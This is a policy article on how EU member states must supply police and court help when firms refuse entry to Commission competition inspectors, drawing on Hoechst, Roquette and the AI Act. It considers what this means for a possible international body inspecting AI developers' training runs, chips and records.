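# Police help for EU inspectors when firms refuse entry, and what international AI inspectors could use instead

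## Inspectors without a police force

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, enforces the EU's competition law, which forbids cartels and the abuse of market power. When the Commission suspects a company of breaking that law, it can send inspectors to the company's offices without warning, which lawyers call a dawn raid. Companies usually let the inspectors in, but sometimes a company's lawyer meets them at reception and refuses them entry.

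When a firm refuses entry, the inspectors have a legal right to be in the building but no power to force their way in. They carry no weapons, cannot arrest anyone, and may not push past a guard or break a lock. For that they need the police of the country they are in, and EU law obliges that country to help. Inspectors sent to AI companies under an international treaty would face a harder version of this problem, because the country whose police they needed might itself be involved in whatever they had come to look for.

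### At reception

Most of the inspectors are officials of the Commission's competition department. The Commission can authorise others, such as computer specialists, to go with them, and officials of the national competition authority may join with the same powers. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) lists those powers, which come from Regulation 1/2003, the law that governs how the Commission investigates competition cases. Inspectors may enter any premises, land or vehicle of the firm, examine and copy business records on any medium, seal rooms and files, and ask staff to explain what they find. The legal term for the firm is "undertaking", which covers any body engaged in economic activity, including a state-owned one.

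The Commission makes submitting to these powers a legal duty for the firm by adopting a formal inspection decision, which it can do without first asking a judge. The firm can challenge the decision before the EU courts, but doing so does not in itself suspend the inspection. At reception, the inspectors hand over a certified copy of the decision and ask someone to sign for it. The signature proves delivery and does not mean that the firm has agreed to anything.

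The Commission can also send inspectors with only a written authorisation, which states who they are, what they are looking into and why. A firm may refuse this kind of inspection without being fined or facing the police. If it lets the inspectors in but gives them incomplete records or misleading answers, the Commission can fine it. Inspectors who come with a decision also carry an authorisation, which shows which individuals may take part; the European Commission's *Inspections* page offers a template. Only a firm that refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by decision is in "opposition", the condition that triggers the member state's duty to help.

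A lawyer can do little to delay such an inspection. The firm may consult outside counsel, but the inspection is lawful even if counsel is absent. According to the European Commission, inspectors will accept a short delay before they start reading and copying, and in the meantime they may enter, serve the decision and occupy the offices they choose. They may explain the possible consequences of a refusal, but need not justify the decision or expand on its subject.

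The fines for obstruction are considerable, though they may not be enough. The Commission can fine a firm up to 1% of its total turnover in the preceding business year for obstruction, and up to 10% for a cartel. A firm with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk up to €200 million by keeping the inspectors out, and up to €2 billion if they came in and found proof of a cartel. The Commission can also add daily penalty payments until the firm gives way, and it may well treat obstruction as a reason to raise a later cartel fine. Still, a firm that knows what is in its files could decide that obstruction is cheaper, and its staff could delete many files before the daily penalties added up to much. This is the practical case for having force available at short notice, even if the police rarely have to use it.

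### Why the EU leaves force to its member states

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, and these do not include an ordinary police force. Even Europol, the EU's police agency, supports national investigators but may not take coercive measures itself, which here means steps taken against a firm's will, such as forcing a door or searching without cooperation. The treaties reserve those measures for national authorities.

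One reason for this is the states' attachment to their own police. Another is that national constitutions protect premises in different ways, and in many countries an officer who forces a door needs a judge's permission and answers to a national court afterwards. A Commission official who forced entry would be outside that system. So the Commission orders the inspection, and the member state supplies the force under its own procedures. Regulation 1/2003 sets the terms of that help, and the EU courts have had to settle how much a national judge may ask before approving it.

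A more general rule, which EU lawyers call sincere cooperation, supports the specific one. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the member states and the EU institutions to help each other carry out tasks that arise from the treaties. Member states must also refrain from anything that could jeopardise the EU's objectives. The duty binds every organ of the state, including its courts, so a national judge who receives a request linked to a Commission inspection must also uphold EU law when handling it.

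Police can get inspectors into a building but cannot easily get them into its computer systems, a limit that matters more as records move off paper. The European Commission expects the firm to cooperate actively. The firm's staff may have to run commands on its systems, block user accounts, disconnect running computers from the network, remove and reinstall drives, and help the inspectors with administrator rights. The inspectors bring their own forensic software and may search servers, cloud services and phones, including private phones that employees use for work. A hostile IT department can still make a lawful search very slow, so once inside, the inspectors have to rely on the threat of fines to secure cooperation.

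### What AI inspectors would come to see

No international body of AI inspectors exists. If states created one by treaty, its staff would probably want to check four things. The first is the training run, the long computation in which a large number of specialised chips turn data into an AI model. A treaty might cap its size or require developers to report it. The second is the chips themselves, including how many there are, where they are, and whether the number matches what their owner has declared. Inspectors might also test finished models for dangerous abilities. Finally, they would want records, such as logs of chip activity, purchase documents and electricity use, because they could not see most of a data centre's past activity by walking through it.

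How much of this they needed would depend on what the states had promised. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a group of countries, led by the United States and China, would cap the size of training runs and curb the riskiest research. They make verification central to it because the parties do not trust each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar case for a more modest scheme in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). It argues that trusted and confidential ways of checking claims about the most capable models, usually called frontier AI, could help to keep rivalry from escalating. A state that cannot check may assume the worst about its rival and speed up.

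The EU comparison is useful because most of the sites that AI inspectors would want to visit belong to private companies. But a Commission decision binds a firm directly, whereas a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that sign it. A company that runs a data centre would owe a foreign inspector nothing until the host state, the state on whose territory the site stands, passed a law creating that duty. The law would have to give AI inspectors the kind of powers that Regulation 1/2003 gives the Commission's inspectors.

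The host state may also have an interest in suspected work at a private company. Some work it owns outright, as with a military computing centre or a state-owned company, but it may also pay for private work through contracts and subsidies, or protect it because it regards the company as a national asset. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American AI laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A government that thinks this way has a reason to keep foreign inspectors out of a laboratory even if it neither owns nor funds it.

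The state may also direct a company's AI work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems, with few rules and little transparency, and that Anthropic had taken its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. There were no inspectors for the government to hide anything from. But a government that can make a private company withdraw its leading models can probably also influence whom the company lets into the building.

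The state hosting a site may not be the state whose work is going on there, a problem competition inspectors meet less often. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres outside China, and in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their access to advanced chips there too, as AsiaOne also reported. Inspectors who wanted to examine a Chinese company's training run might therefore have to ask another country's police to open a building owned by a firm from a third country.

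### Who is refusing

A closed door can mean three quite different things.

A firm may refuse an inspection that its government wants to go ahead. The inspectors then need only a quick way to reach the judge and the police. The EU built its system for this situation.

The state may instead be slow or indifferent, without wanting to hide anything. Its law may have gaps, its judges may never have seen such a request, or no ministry may consider the matter urgent. Help then arrives late or is weak. Preparation and outside pressure can each fix much of this.

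In the remaining case, the state is behind the refusal. It has told the company to keep the inspectors out, or it is the company's owner or main customer and has made clear that it wants them kept out. A duty on the state to send police is then almost useless in practice, because the inspectors would be relying on a state that is itself under suspicion.

Inspectors waiting at reception can't easily tell these cases apart. In each one they meet a guard and a lawyer, and nobody returns their calls. A government that is behind a refusal can avoid admitting it by letting a court application sit for three weeks and blaming the court. Whether that delay matters depends on what the inspectors came for. Nobody can easily hide thousands of chips, or the power lines and cooling plant that serve them, in three weeks, but a company can copy a model to another site and erase the logs in far less time.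 An arrangement that works tolerably well against an indifferent state may therefore fail against a hostile one that pretends to be indifferent.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have shown no sign of giving it. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal, published in full by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according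 to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal itself does not go that far. It asks companies to give independent evaluators sufficient access but does not mention international inspectors or a right of entry, and the Hindustan Times notes that it is not binding and does not create an agency. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Donald Trump rejected the idea in his speech to the UN General Assembly, the news agency AFP reported in *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (Digital Journal, 2026). Although Britain did not sign, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch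 government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". An incident channel depends on what each side chooses to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close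 to the most the relationship could bear.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not change this much. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He did not describe any way for either side to check whether the other was complying. The Chinese government spoke of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

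Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers on how the two countries might verify each other's commitments. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

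## How a member state must help when a firm refuses

Article 20 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) sets out the member state's duty to assist. Paragraphs 4 to 8 cover the steps from the Commission's decision to the arrival of the police.

### From the decision to the open door

The Commission starts by adopting an inspection decision, which under Article 20(4) must state the inspection's subject, purpose and start date, the penalties for refusing, and the firm's right to challenge the decision in the EU court. Before adopting it, the Commission must consult the member state's competition authority, so some of that state's officials know about the inspection before the firm does. This makes sense in the EU, where the national authority enforces the same competition rules as the Commission. AI inspectors who suspected the host state itself would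 have to skip this consultation, because it would warn the people they were investigating.

Article 20(5) also obliges the national authority's officials to assist actively during the inspection if the Commission asks. An official who knows the local courts and police can therefore be present when the firm refuses entry.

The inspectors decide whether the firm has refused. Under Article 20(6), the member state's duty to assist begins when they "find that an undertaking opposes" the inspection. No court or ministry has to confirm the finding, and the regulation prescribes no form for it. A careful team will still record who refused, when and on what grounds, because a national judge may want these details within hours and the Commission will need them if it fines the firm. A firm can also oppose an inspection after letting the inspectors in, for example by refusing to unlock a server room.

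When a firm refuses entry, Article 20(6) requires the member state to give the inspectors "the necessary assistance" and, where appropriate, to call on the police or an equivalent enforcement authority. The help has to enable the inspectors to carry out the inspection, so a state that only sent an officer to persuade the firm would not have met its duty if the firm still refused. The duty rests on the member state as a whole. Article 20(6) does not name an office that must respond to the inspectors, and it sets no deadline.

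In some countries, a judge must approve the use of force first. Article 20(7) makes it compulsory to apply for that approval, and allows the application to be made before the inspection starts, in case the firm refuses. With this precautionary authorisation, the police can wait nearby, and a refusal delays the inspectors by minutes instead of days. Otherwise, the inspectors may have to wait while somebody drafts an application, finds a judge and answers the judge's questions. By then the firm knows exactly what the Commission suspects, because it has a copy of the decision.

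Finally the police open the door and deal with anyone who stands in the way, and the inspectors search.

While the firm keeps refusing, the daily penalty can reach 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for a firm with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

The Commission wants to change parts of this system, mainly because records have moved from paper to digital form. Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids?* points out that the Commission's powers depend on physical entry to a building. The Commission has been reviewing Regulation 1/2003 since March 2022. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the changes under discussion include stronger powers to preserve and collect digital evidence and a new power to interview individuals, with a draft expected in the first half of 2027.

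### Hoechst and the judge who said no

The duty to assist dates from the EU's first regulation on competition enforcement, Regulation 17 of 6 February 1962. Article 14(6) obliged member states to give Commission officials "the necessary assistance" when a firm opposed an investigation, and gave them until 1 October 1962 to take the measures they needed. The article did not mention police, judges or applications made in advance. It also left open how much a national judge could ask before approving force, and that uncertainty delayed an inspection in 1987 by more than two months.

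The firm was Hoechst, a German chemical company. The Commission suspected several producers of fixing prices and delivery quotas for PVC and polyethylene, two common plastics. On 15 January 1987 it ordered an inspection of Hoechst, which its inspectors tried to carry out on 20, 22 and 23 January. Hoechst refused to submit, saying the inspectors had come to carry out an unlawful search. It later argued in court that a judge had to issue a warrant before any search.

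The Court of Justice's *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) gives the dates of what followed. On 3 February the Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ecus a day (the ecu was the euro's predecessor as an accounting unit). Germany's federal cartel office, which had to provide the assistance, asked the local court in Frankfurt for a search warrant. The court refused on 12 February because nobody had shown it facts that justified suspecting a cartel. Meanwhile Hoechst asked the President of the Court of Justice to suspend the inspection decision and the penalty, and he declined on 26 March. Five days later the cartel office obtained a warrant from the same Frankfurt court, issued directly in the Commission's name. The inspectors inspected the firm on 2 and 3 April, 72 days after their first attempt.

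In May 1988 the Commission fixed the total penalty at 55,000 ecus, for the 55 days from 6 February to 1 April. This was a tiny sum for Hoechst, one of Europe's largest chemical companies. The company also had ten weeks in which it could have destroyed papers if it had wanted to.

Hoechst challenged the decisions and lost on every point when the Court ruled on 21 September 1989. The Court also rejected the Commission's claim that its officials could search a firm without involving the national authorities or following national procedure, holding that this misread Regulation 17.

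The Court of Justice's distinction between firms that submit to an inspection and firms that oppose it still applies. If a firm submits, however unwillingly, the inspectors may enter the rooms they choose, ask for documents and have someone show them what is in a cupboard. They may not force open doors or cupboards, compel staff to open them, or search without the management's permission. If the firm opposes the inspection, they may search without its cooperation, but only with the help of the national authorities and within the safeguards of national law.

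The Court also held that a national judge could check that the Commission's decision was genuine and that the planned force was neither arbitrary nor excessive, and could make sure that the police followed national rules. The judge could not decide afresh whether the Commission needed to inspect. The Commission had to make sure that the judge had everything needed for this check. The Court did not say what that included, so it was still unclear whether the Frankfurt court had been entitled to ask for facts.

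### Roquette Frères and what the judge must hear

The answer came from a case in which the firm did not refuse entry. Roquette Frères, a French company, sold sodium gluconate, a chemical used in industrial cleaning and in concrete. On 10 September 1998 the Commission ordered it to submit to an inspection. The decision described the suspected cartel in some detail. Under the alleged arrangement, competitors met regularly to share out the market and agree minimum prices, and a firm that had sold more than its share had to try to sell less in the next period.

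The Commission asked the French government to have assistance ready in case Roquette refused. On 14 September the French authorities applied to the president of the regional court in Lille for an order, attaching little more than the inspection decision and the Hoechst judgment. The judge granted it the same day. The authorities served the order on 16 September, and the inspection took place that day and the next. Roquette cooperated but expressed reservations about the copying of some documents.

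It then appealed against the order, arguing that the judge had approved the use of force without seeing any evidence. France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, found that the judge had no evidence to look at, even though French constitutional law required the judge to verify that a search was justified in the particular case. It asked the Court of Justice whether a national judge could refuse an order for lack of evidence.

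In *Roquette Frères* (22 October 2002), the Court of Justice separated two checks. To establish that force would not be arbitrary, the judge must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect this particular firm. To decide whether force would be proportionate, the judge asks whether it is a suitable way to make the inspection possible and whether the intrusion would be intolerable compared with what the Commission hopes to achieve. The judge may refuse if the suspected harm to competition is minimal, if the firm probably played only a very limited part, or if the evidence sought is peripheral.

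To make these checks possible, the Commission must in principle give the judge:

- a description of the essential features of the suspected infringement, including at least the market affected and the kind of restriction suspected;
- an explanation of how it believes the firm was involved;
- detailed explanations showing that it has solid information and evidence for suspecting the firm;
- as precise an account as possible of the evidence it is looking for, the matters the inspection will cover and the powers of its inspectors;
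- if it wants a precautionary authorisation, an explanation of why it would be impossible or very difficult to establish the facts without one.

The third item requires the Commission only to explain that it has evidence, and the judge may not demand the evidence itself. The Court gave two main reasons. Many cartel cases start with an informant, and passing papers to national authorities could reveal who that person is. The Commission also often inspects several firms in different countries on the same morning. If each national judge had to receive and read a file first, the inspections would be hard to carry out at the same time, and a firm inspected first might warn the others.

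The information also does not have to be in any particular form. The Commission can include it in the inspection decision or in the request for assistance, or give it orally, for example by telephone, when the judge asks a question.

In Roquette's own case, the Court thought the Commission had said enough. The decision did not reveal whether the Commission was relying on a complaint, a witness or a document, but it described the meetings so specifically that a judge could conclude that evidence existed. The test is somewhat uncomfortable, because a detailed account can still be untrue. It can still work because national judges have reason to trust the Commission's description of its own file, and the EU courts can review the matter later.

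### When the judge can still refuse

The Council adopted Regulation 1/2003 eight weeks after the Roquette ruling and wrote most of these rules into Article 20(8). The national judge must check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. To assess proportionality, the judge may ask the Commission for detailed explanations, particularly of its grounds for suspicion, the seriousness of the suspected infringement and the firm's involvement. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the information in the Commission's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision is lawful.

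Suppose the Commission wants to search a small distributor that attended a single meeting of a suspected cartel. The national judge may ask what the distributor did there and may refuse to send in the police if it did very little. But the judge cannot refuse on the ground that a letter asking for documents would have worked just as well, because the Commission decides whether to send a letter or inspect. A firm that disagrees with that decision must complain to the EU courts.

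The Council of the European Union confirmed in the preamble that a judge may ask the Commission for the information needed to check that the force is proportionate, and could refuse the authorisation without it. Article 20(8) itself does not mention refusing authorisation, and the judge may not review the necessity of the inspection or the Commission's file. However, the duty to check proportionality would mean little if the Commission could obtain authorisation without answering the judge's questions.

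A judge who finds the explanations inadequate cannot reject the application straight away. Under the Roquette ruling, the judge must tell the Commission, or the national authority that applied, as quickly as possible what is missing. The Commission must then provide the missing information with minimal delay. The judge may refuse only if the Commission does not respond, or if its answer still leaves the judge unable to conclude that force would be justified. The Court of Justice derived this from the duty of sincere cooperation. If the rule had applied in February 1987, the Frankfurt court would have had to ask for the missing facts before turning the cartel office away, and the Commission might have entered Hoechst's premises within days.

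A doubtful judge can also refer a question about EU law to the Court of Justice. In a dawn raid this can do as much damage as refusing the order, because it delays the order and may make the request public, which would alert the firm before anyone arrives. The Court warned that a later inspection might then serve no useful purpose. In Roquette's case the reference did no harm, because the Commission had already made its copies.

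National law also still governs how the authorities use force. At the time of the Roquette case, a French judge who authorised an entry had to appoint senior law enforcement officers to assist in the operation and report back on its progress. Such rules protect the firm without reopening the question of whether the Commission should inspect it.

### Private homes

At business premises, a judge is involved only if national law requires it. Article 21 of Regulation 1/2003 also lets the Commission order inspections of other premises, including the homes of directors, managers and other staff, but there it needs a national judge's authorisation before entering, even if national law does not require it. The Council extended the power to homes because experience had shown that people sometimes keep business records there.

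The conditions are stricter too. The Commission must reasonably suspect that the home contains business records that could help to prove a serious violation, and its decision must give the reasons for that suspicion. The judge considers how important the evidence is, how likely it is to be there, how serious the case is and how involved the firm is. Inspectors may enter the home and read and copy records, but Article 21 does not give them the powers they have at the office to seal rooms and question staff.

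The state's duty to assist also applies to homes, where it matters more because the provisions on fines and daily penalties for refusing an inspection refer only to inspections under Article 20. If a director refuses to let inspectors into their home, the firm faces no fine or daily penalty under those provisions, and the Commission has to rely on the judge and the police.

In October 2025 an Advocate General, one of the independent advisers who give the Court of Justice an opinion before it rules, considered again when competition authorities need prior authorisation. Under the opinion, in Imagens Médicas, the cases that need it include inspections of private homes and searches meant to incriminate an individual under criminal law. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), the Advocate General also accepts that member states may require prior authorisation in other cases.

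### Is the judge a formality?

Critics of this system argue that a judge who cannot see the file or assess the need for an inspection has little to judge. Nils Wahl, another Advocate General, came close to this view in a case brought by the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. In his opinion of 12 February 2015 (date inferred from Lamadrid and Villiers, *Anyone for a spot of fishing?*, 2015), he considered the national judge's check so limited that the judge was very unlikely to refuse. He described the Commission's decision-making as "subject to so few (judicial or administrative) prior controls" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*).

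The Lille order seems to support his view. The judge had two documents, one of them an old judgment, and signed the order on the day of the application. The clearest example of a judge saying no is the Frankfurt refusal, which came before the Court had set any limits on what national judges could ask.

Deutsche Bahn argued that three inspection decisions from 2011 violated its fundamental rights because no judge had approved them in advance. Wahl rejected the argument because the EU courts could review the decisions afterwards, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission dawn raids* (2015). The Court of Justice agreed on 18 June 2015. According to Eurojus's summary of the judgment, the Court found that firms are protected well enough because the decision has to state what the inspection is about and the EU courts offer full judicial review after the inspection.

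That later review can lead the Court to annul an inspection, as it did with two inspections in the same judgment. According to JD Supra, the Commission's officials went into the first inspection knowing of another possible infringement that the decision did not mention, and the documents they found there prompted the follow-up visits. If the EU courts annul an inspection decision, the Commission may not use what it collected under that decision as evidence of an infringement, so it has good reason to get its decisions right before anyone calls the police.

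The weakness of the reply is that court rulings come late. Deutsche Bahn waited four years for its ruling, and Hoechst waited more than two. Even if a court then excludes a document from a cartel case, officials will already have read it. That may be tolerable for price lists. An annulment would help an AI developer much less if foreign inspectors had seen its training methods, because excluding evidence from a legal case would not stop a rival from using any methods it had learned about.

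The criticism seems right about half of the national judge's work. The judge's review of whether the Commission should inspect at all is close to a formality. The Court intended this, because otherwise courts in 27 countries could each block an inspection on different grounds. The judge has some real power over whether the police should force their way into a particular firm, though mostly the power to make the Commission explain itself. The arrangement is fair to the firm only because another court can examine everything that the national judge cannot. An international AI body that wanted national judges to accept such a narrow role would have to offer them a court of that kind, and none exists for AI today.

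### The same clause in other EU laws

Article 23 of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, closely follows the competition rules. If a platform company opposes an inspection, the member state must help the Commission, with the police where appropriate, and the national judge is bound by the same limits as in competition cases. The Commission can also require the firm to explain its IT systems and algorithms during the inspection.

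The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that plans for the failure of large banks in the euro area, may inspect their premises. If a bank refuses, the national authority responsible for bank failures must help, and must turn to other authorities if it lacks the necessary powers. Under a 2024 regulation, national financial supervisors have a similar duty when a firm refuses inspectors from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority. In both fields the judge may check that the decision is authentic and that force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review the need for the inspection. Inspections of nuclear material are an exception, because the Euratom treaty lets the Commission obtain an order from the President of the Court of Justice.

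EU legislators evidently regard the clause as a reliable model, but its repetition is weaker evidence that it works outside competition law. It has been used in competition law for decades, while the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, for example, will not begin supervising firms directly until 2028.

### Can the Commission enter an AI company?

EU law now contains a version of the clause for AI, but it doesn't cover everything an AI company does. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the Commission different powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, than over AI systems, the products that companies build with those models.

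The Commission oversees AI models mainly from a distance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents from model providers, obtain access to their models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The original 2024 Act lets it request access to a model through a technical interface or to the source code. Neither that Act's provisions on enforcement against model providers nor Wilson Sonsini's summary includes a power to enter a building.

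The Commission does have such a power for some AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act and gave wider powers to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. During the negotiations, member states worked on a text with inspection powers "comparable to those found in competition law", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The version that Parliament approved on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, allows the AI Office to conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

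The new Article 75a closely follows the competition model (amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, 2026). If national law requires a judge's authorisation for an on-site inspection, the AI Office must apply for it, and may also apply as a precaution. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask about the grounds for suspicion, but may not review whether the inspection is needed or demand the case file. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

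The amended AI Act's duty to assist is weaker, however, than the one in Regulation 1/2003. Article 20(6) of Regulation 1/2003 requires the member state to help, and to call in the police where appropriate. The corresponding paragraph of the AI Act requires "the authorities involved in the application of this Regulation", which will mostly be regulators, to provide necessary assistance within their national procedures. It does not mention the police. The reference to coercive measures shows that legislators expected force to be possible, and a member state would still owe the Commission sincere cooperation. But if a firm refused entry to a data centre, Commission officials would have a less explicit text to rely on when asking the local police for help.

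The power also covers only certain AI systems, mainly those whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. A chatbot built on its maker's own model is one example. The power extends to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Some systems are exempt, including some used by law enforcement and border authorities.

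A company that both trains a model and sells a chatbot could therefore face an on-site inspection over the chatbot. It is less clear whether the Commission could then use what it found to enforce the separate rules on models. One could argue that it could, because the amended Act limits the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation. That argument would not work against a company that supplies a model to others and offers no system of its own, unless the model ends up in one of the large platforms.

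Even for a company that sells a chatbot, the inspection has to concern a system covered by the AI Act. A model that is still in training and not yet built into a product would ordinarily fall outside the inspection power. So would a system used only for military or national security purposes, because the Act does not apply to such systems. Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably want to see both.

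## Where the EU guarantee is weak: national differences and unwilling states

The duty to help Commission inspectors is the same in every member state, but each state decides who applies to a judge, which judge rules and who forces entry. How long a firm can keep inspectors waiting at reception therefore depends partly on the country. The arrangement also relies on the state being willing to help, and the EU has only slow ways to compel an unwilling one.

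### National routes through the door

*Investigatory powers and procedural safeguards* (Luchtman and Vervaele, 2017) compares how six countries help EU inspectors. The table combines its account of the law at the time with French, Irish and former British legislation. Entries in the table refer to business premises unless they mention homes.

| Country | Who applies | Who decides | When an order is needed | Who uses force | Evidence on speed |
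|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Nobody, except for homes | District Court of Rotterdam, for homes | Only for homes | Competition authority, alone or with police | Police ended a refusal after 47 minutes in 2002 |
| Germany | Federal cartel office | Local court where the office has its seat | Before a search, unless there is imminent danger | Cartel office staff | The office asks for the order in advance |
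| Italy | Competition authority | Judicial authority | For locked doors, searches of a person and legally privileged documents | Financial police | No court step if nothing is locked |
| France | Competition authority or economy ministry | Liberties and detention judge | Before a forced search | Competition officials, with police officers present | A judge signed on the day of the application in 1998 |
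| Ireland | Authorised officer, on oath | District Court | For a search under warrant | Authorised officer, with police if needed | No known figures |
| United Kingdom (until Brexit) | Office of Fair Trading | High Court, or Court of Session in Scotland | If the firm obstructed the inspection or seemed likely to | Named official and those accompanying them | Warrant available in advance and valid for a month |

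The Dutch route is the shortest because it does not involve a judge. In 2002 Koninklijke Wegenbouw Stevin, a Dutch road builder, kept Commission inspectors outside for 47 minutes and demanded that they wait for its outside lawyers. Dutch officials called the police at the Commission's request, and the firm let the inspectors in only when the police arrived, according to The In-House Lawyer's *It's a new dawn, it's a new day*. The inspection was under the older Regulation 17, but the Dutch competition authority could still enforce entry, alone or with the police, when Luchtman and Vervaele made their comparison.

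Germany requires a judge's order, which the federal cartel office requests before the inspection because nobody can know beforehand whether a firm will refuse. The office produces the order only if necessary. It applies to the local court where it is based, now Bonn, so that the same court can build up experience. In 1987 the office had to persuade a court in Frankfurt to let inspectors into Hoechst.

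German judges still have little practice with this kind of search. In its own cases the cartel office usually relies on the rules of criminal procedure, so the separate administrative power matters mainly for helping the Commission. According to Luchtman and Vervaele, judges usually grant the order, but under the German test they must consider whether other methods of investigation would be less promising. That is close to deciding whether the inspection is necessary, which EU law does not allow a national judge to do. A German judge handling a Commission request would have to disregard that part of the test.

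In Italy the competition authority has no power to force a firm to cooperate, so it brings the Guardia di Finanza, a police force that specialises in tax and financial crime. Its officers can search business premises without the firm's consent. They usually don't need a court order, but a locked door is one of the exceptions, so a firm that locks its doors may be harder to search than one that only objects.

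French competition officials can enter business premises and ask for explanations without a judge's approval, but this ordinary power doesn't allow them to search or seize anything. For a forced search, they need an order from the liberties and detention judge, who rules on intrusive measures in criminal and some administrative investigations. In the Roquette case, the judge in Lille issued the order two days before the inspectors arrived, so needing it did not delay them at reception.

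The former British law was unusually explicit. The 2007 version of section 62 of the Competition Act, *Power to enter business premises under a warrant*, required a High Court judge to issue a warrant if the Commission had ordered the inspection, the firm was obstructing it or was likely to, and the planned measures were neither arbitrary nor excessive. Obstruction counted as likely if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that the firm would hide, remove, tamper with or destroy records. The warrant allowed a named British official to use reasonable force, and its wording extended that permission to accompanying Commission officials, who do not have this power under EU law.

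In Ireland an officer must give a District Court judge information on oath. Under a provision in force since September 2023, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Search warrants relevant to assisting the European Commission with an inspection*, the judge must receive enough information to carry out the checks set by Regulation 1/2003. The officer will normally depend on the Commission for this, because the file is in Brussels. An Irish warrant application therefore needs preparation, even though the judge may not see the file.

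These differences matter most when the Commission wants to enter several firms on the same morning. The slowest court can then delay all the inspections, unless the Commission obtains its court orders in advance.

National differences have also discouraged the Commission from handing inspections over entirely to national authorities. Article 22 of Regulation 1/2003 allows it to ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf under national law. In a review of the regulation's first five years, the European Commission (2009) reported that it had done this in France and Germany in February 2005, while investigating flat-glass producers. It said practical and legal problems had kept it from using the method extensively, partly because differences between national procedures then affected its own cases. German administrative law, for instance, does not generally protect a firm's correspondence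 with its lawyers from seizure, whereas EU law protects some correspondence with external lawyers. Luchtman and Vervaele considered it unsettled whether the EU protection would apply if German officials inspected for the Commission.

OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, was in a weaker position than the competition inspectors. It could inspect companies suspected of defrauding the EU budget, but Luchtman and Vervaele found that it could neither use police powers nor impose daily penalties on a company that refused. It depended on national enforcement, which its partner office in some countries could not provide. In the Netherlands, for example, the competition authority could force entry for the Commission's cartel inspectors, but the customs unit that assisted OLAF could not. A treaty that only required states to assist AI inspectors under national law could likewise leave them with a local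 partner that has no power to force entry.

### How often inspectors have needed force

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many firms have refused entry since Regulation 1/2003 took effect in May 2004, or how often the police have had to help. The Commission says it carried out 29 inspections in cartel cases between then and the end of 2008, as well as inspections in other competition cases. By August 2024 it had adopted 225 enforcement decisions (EU Reporter, *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*, 2024). These figures do not show how many inspections firms opposed.

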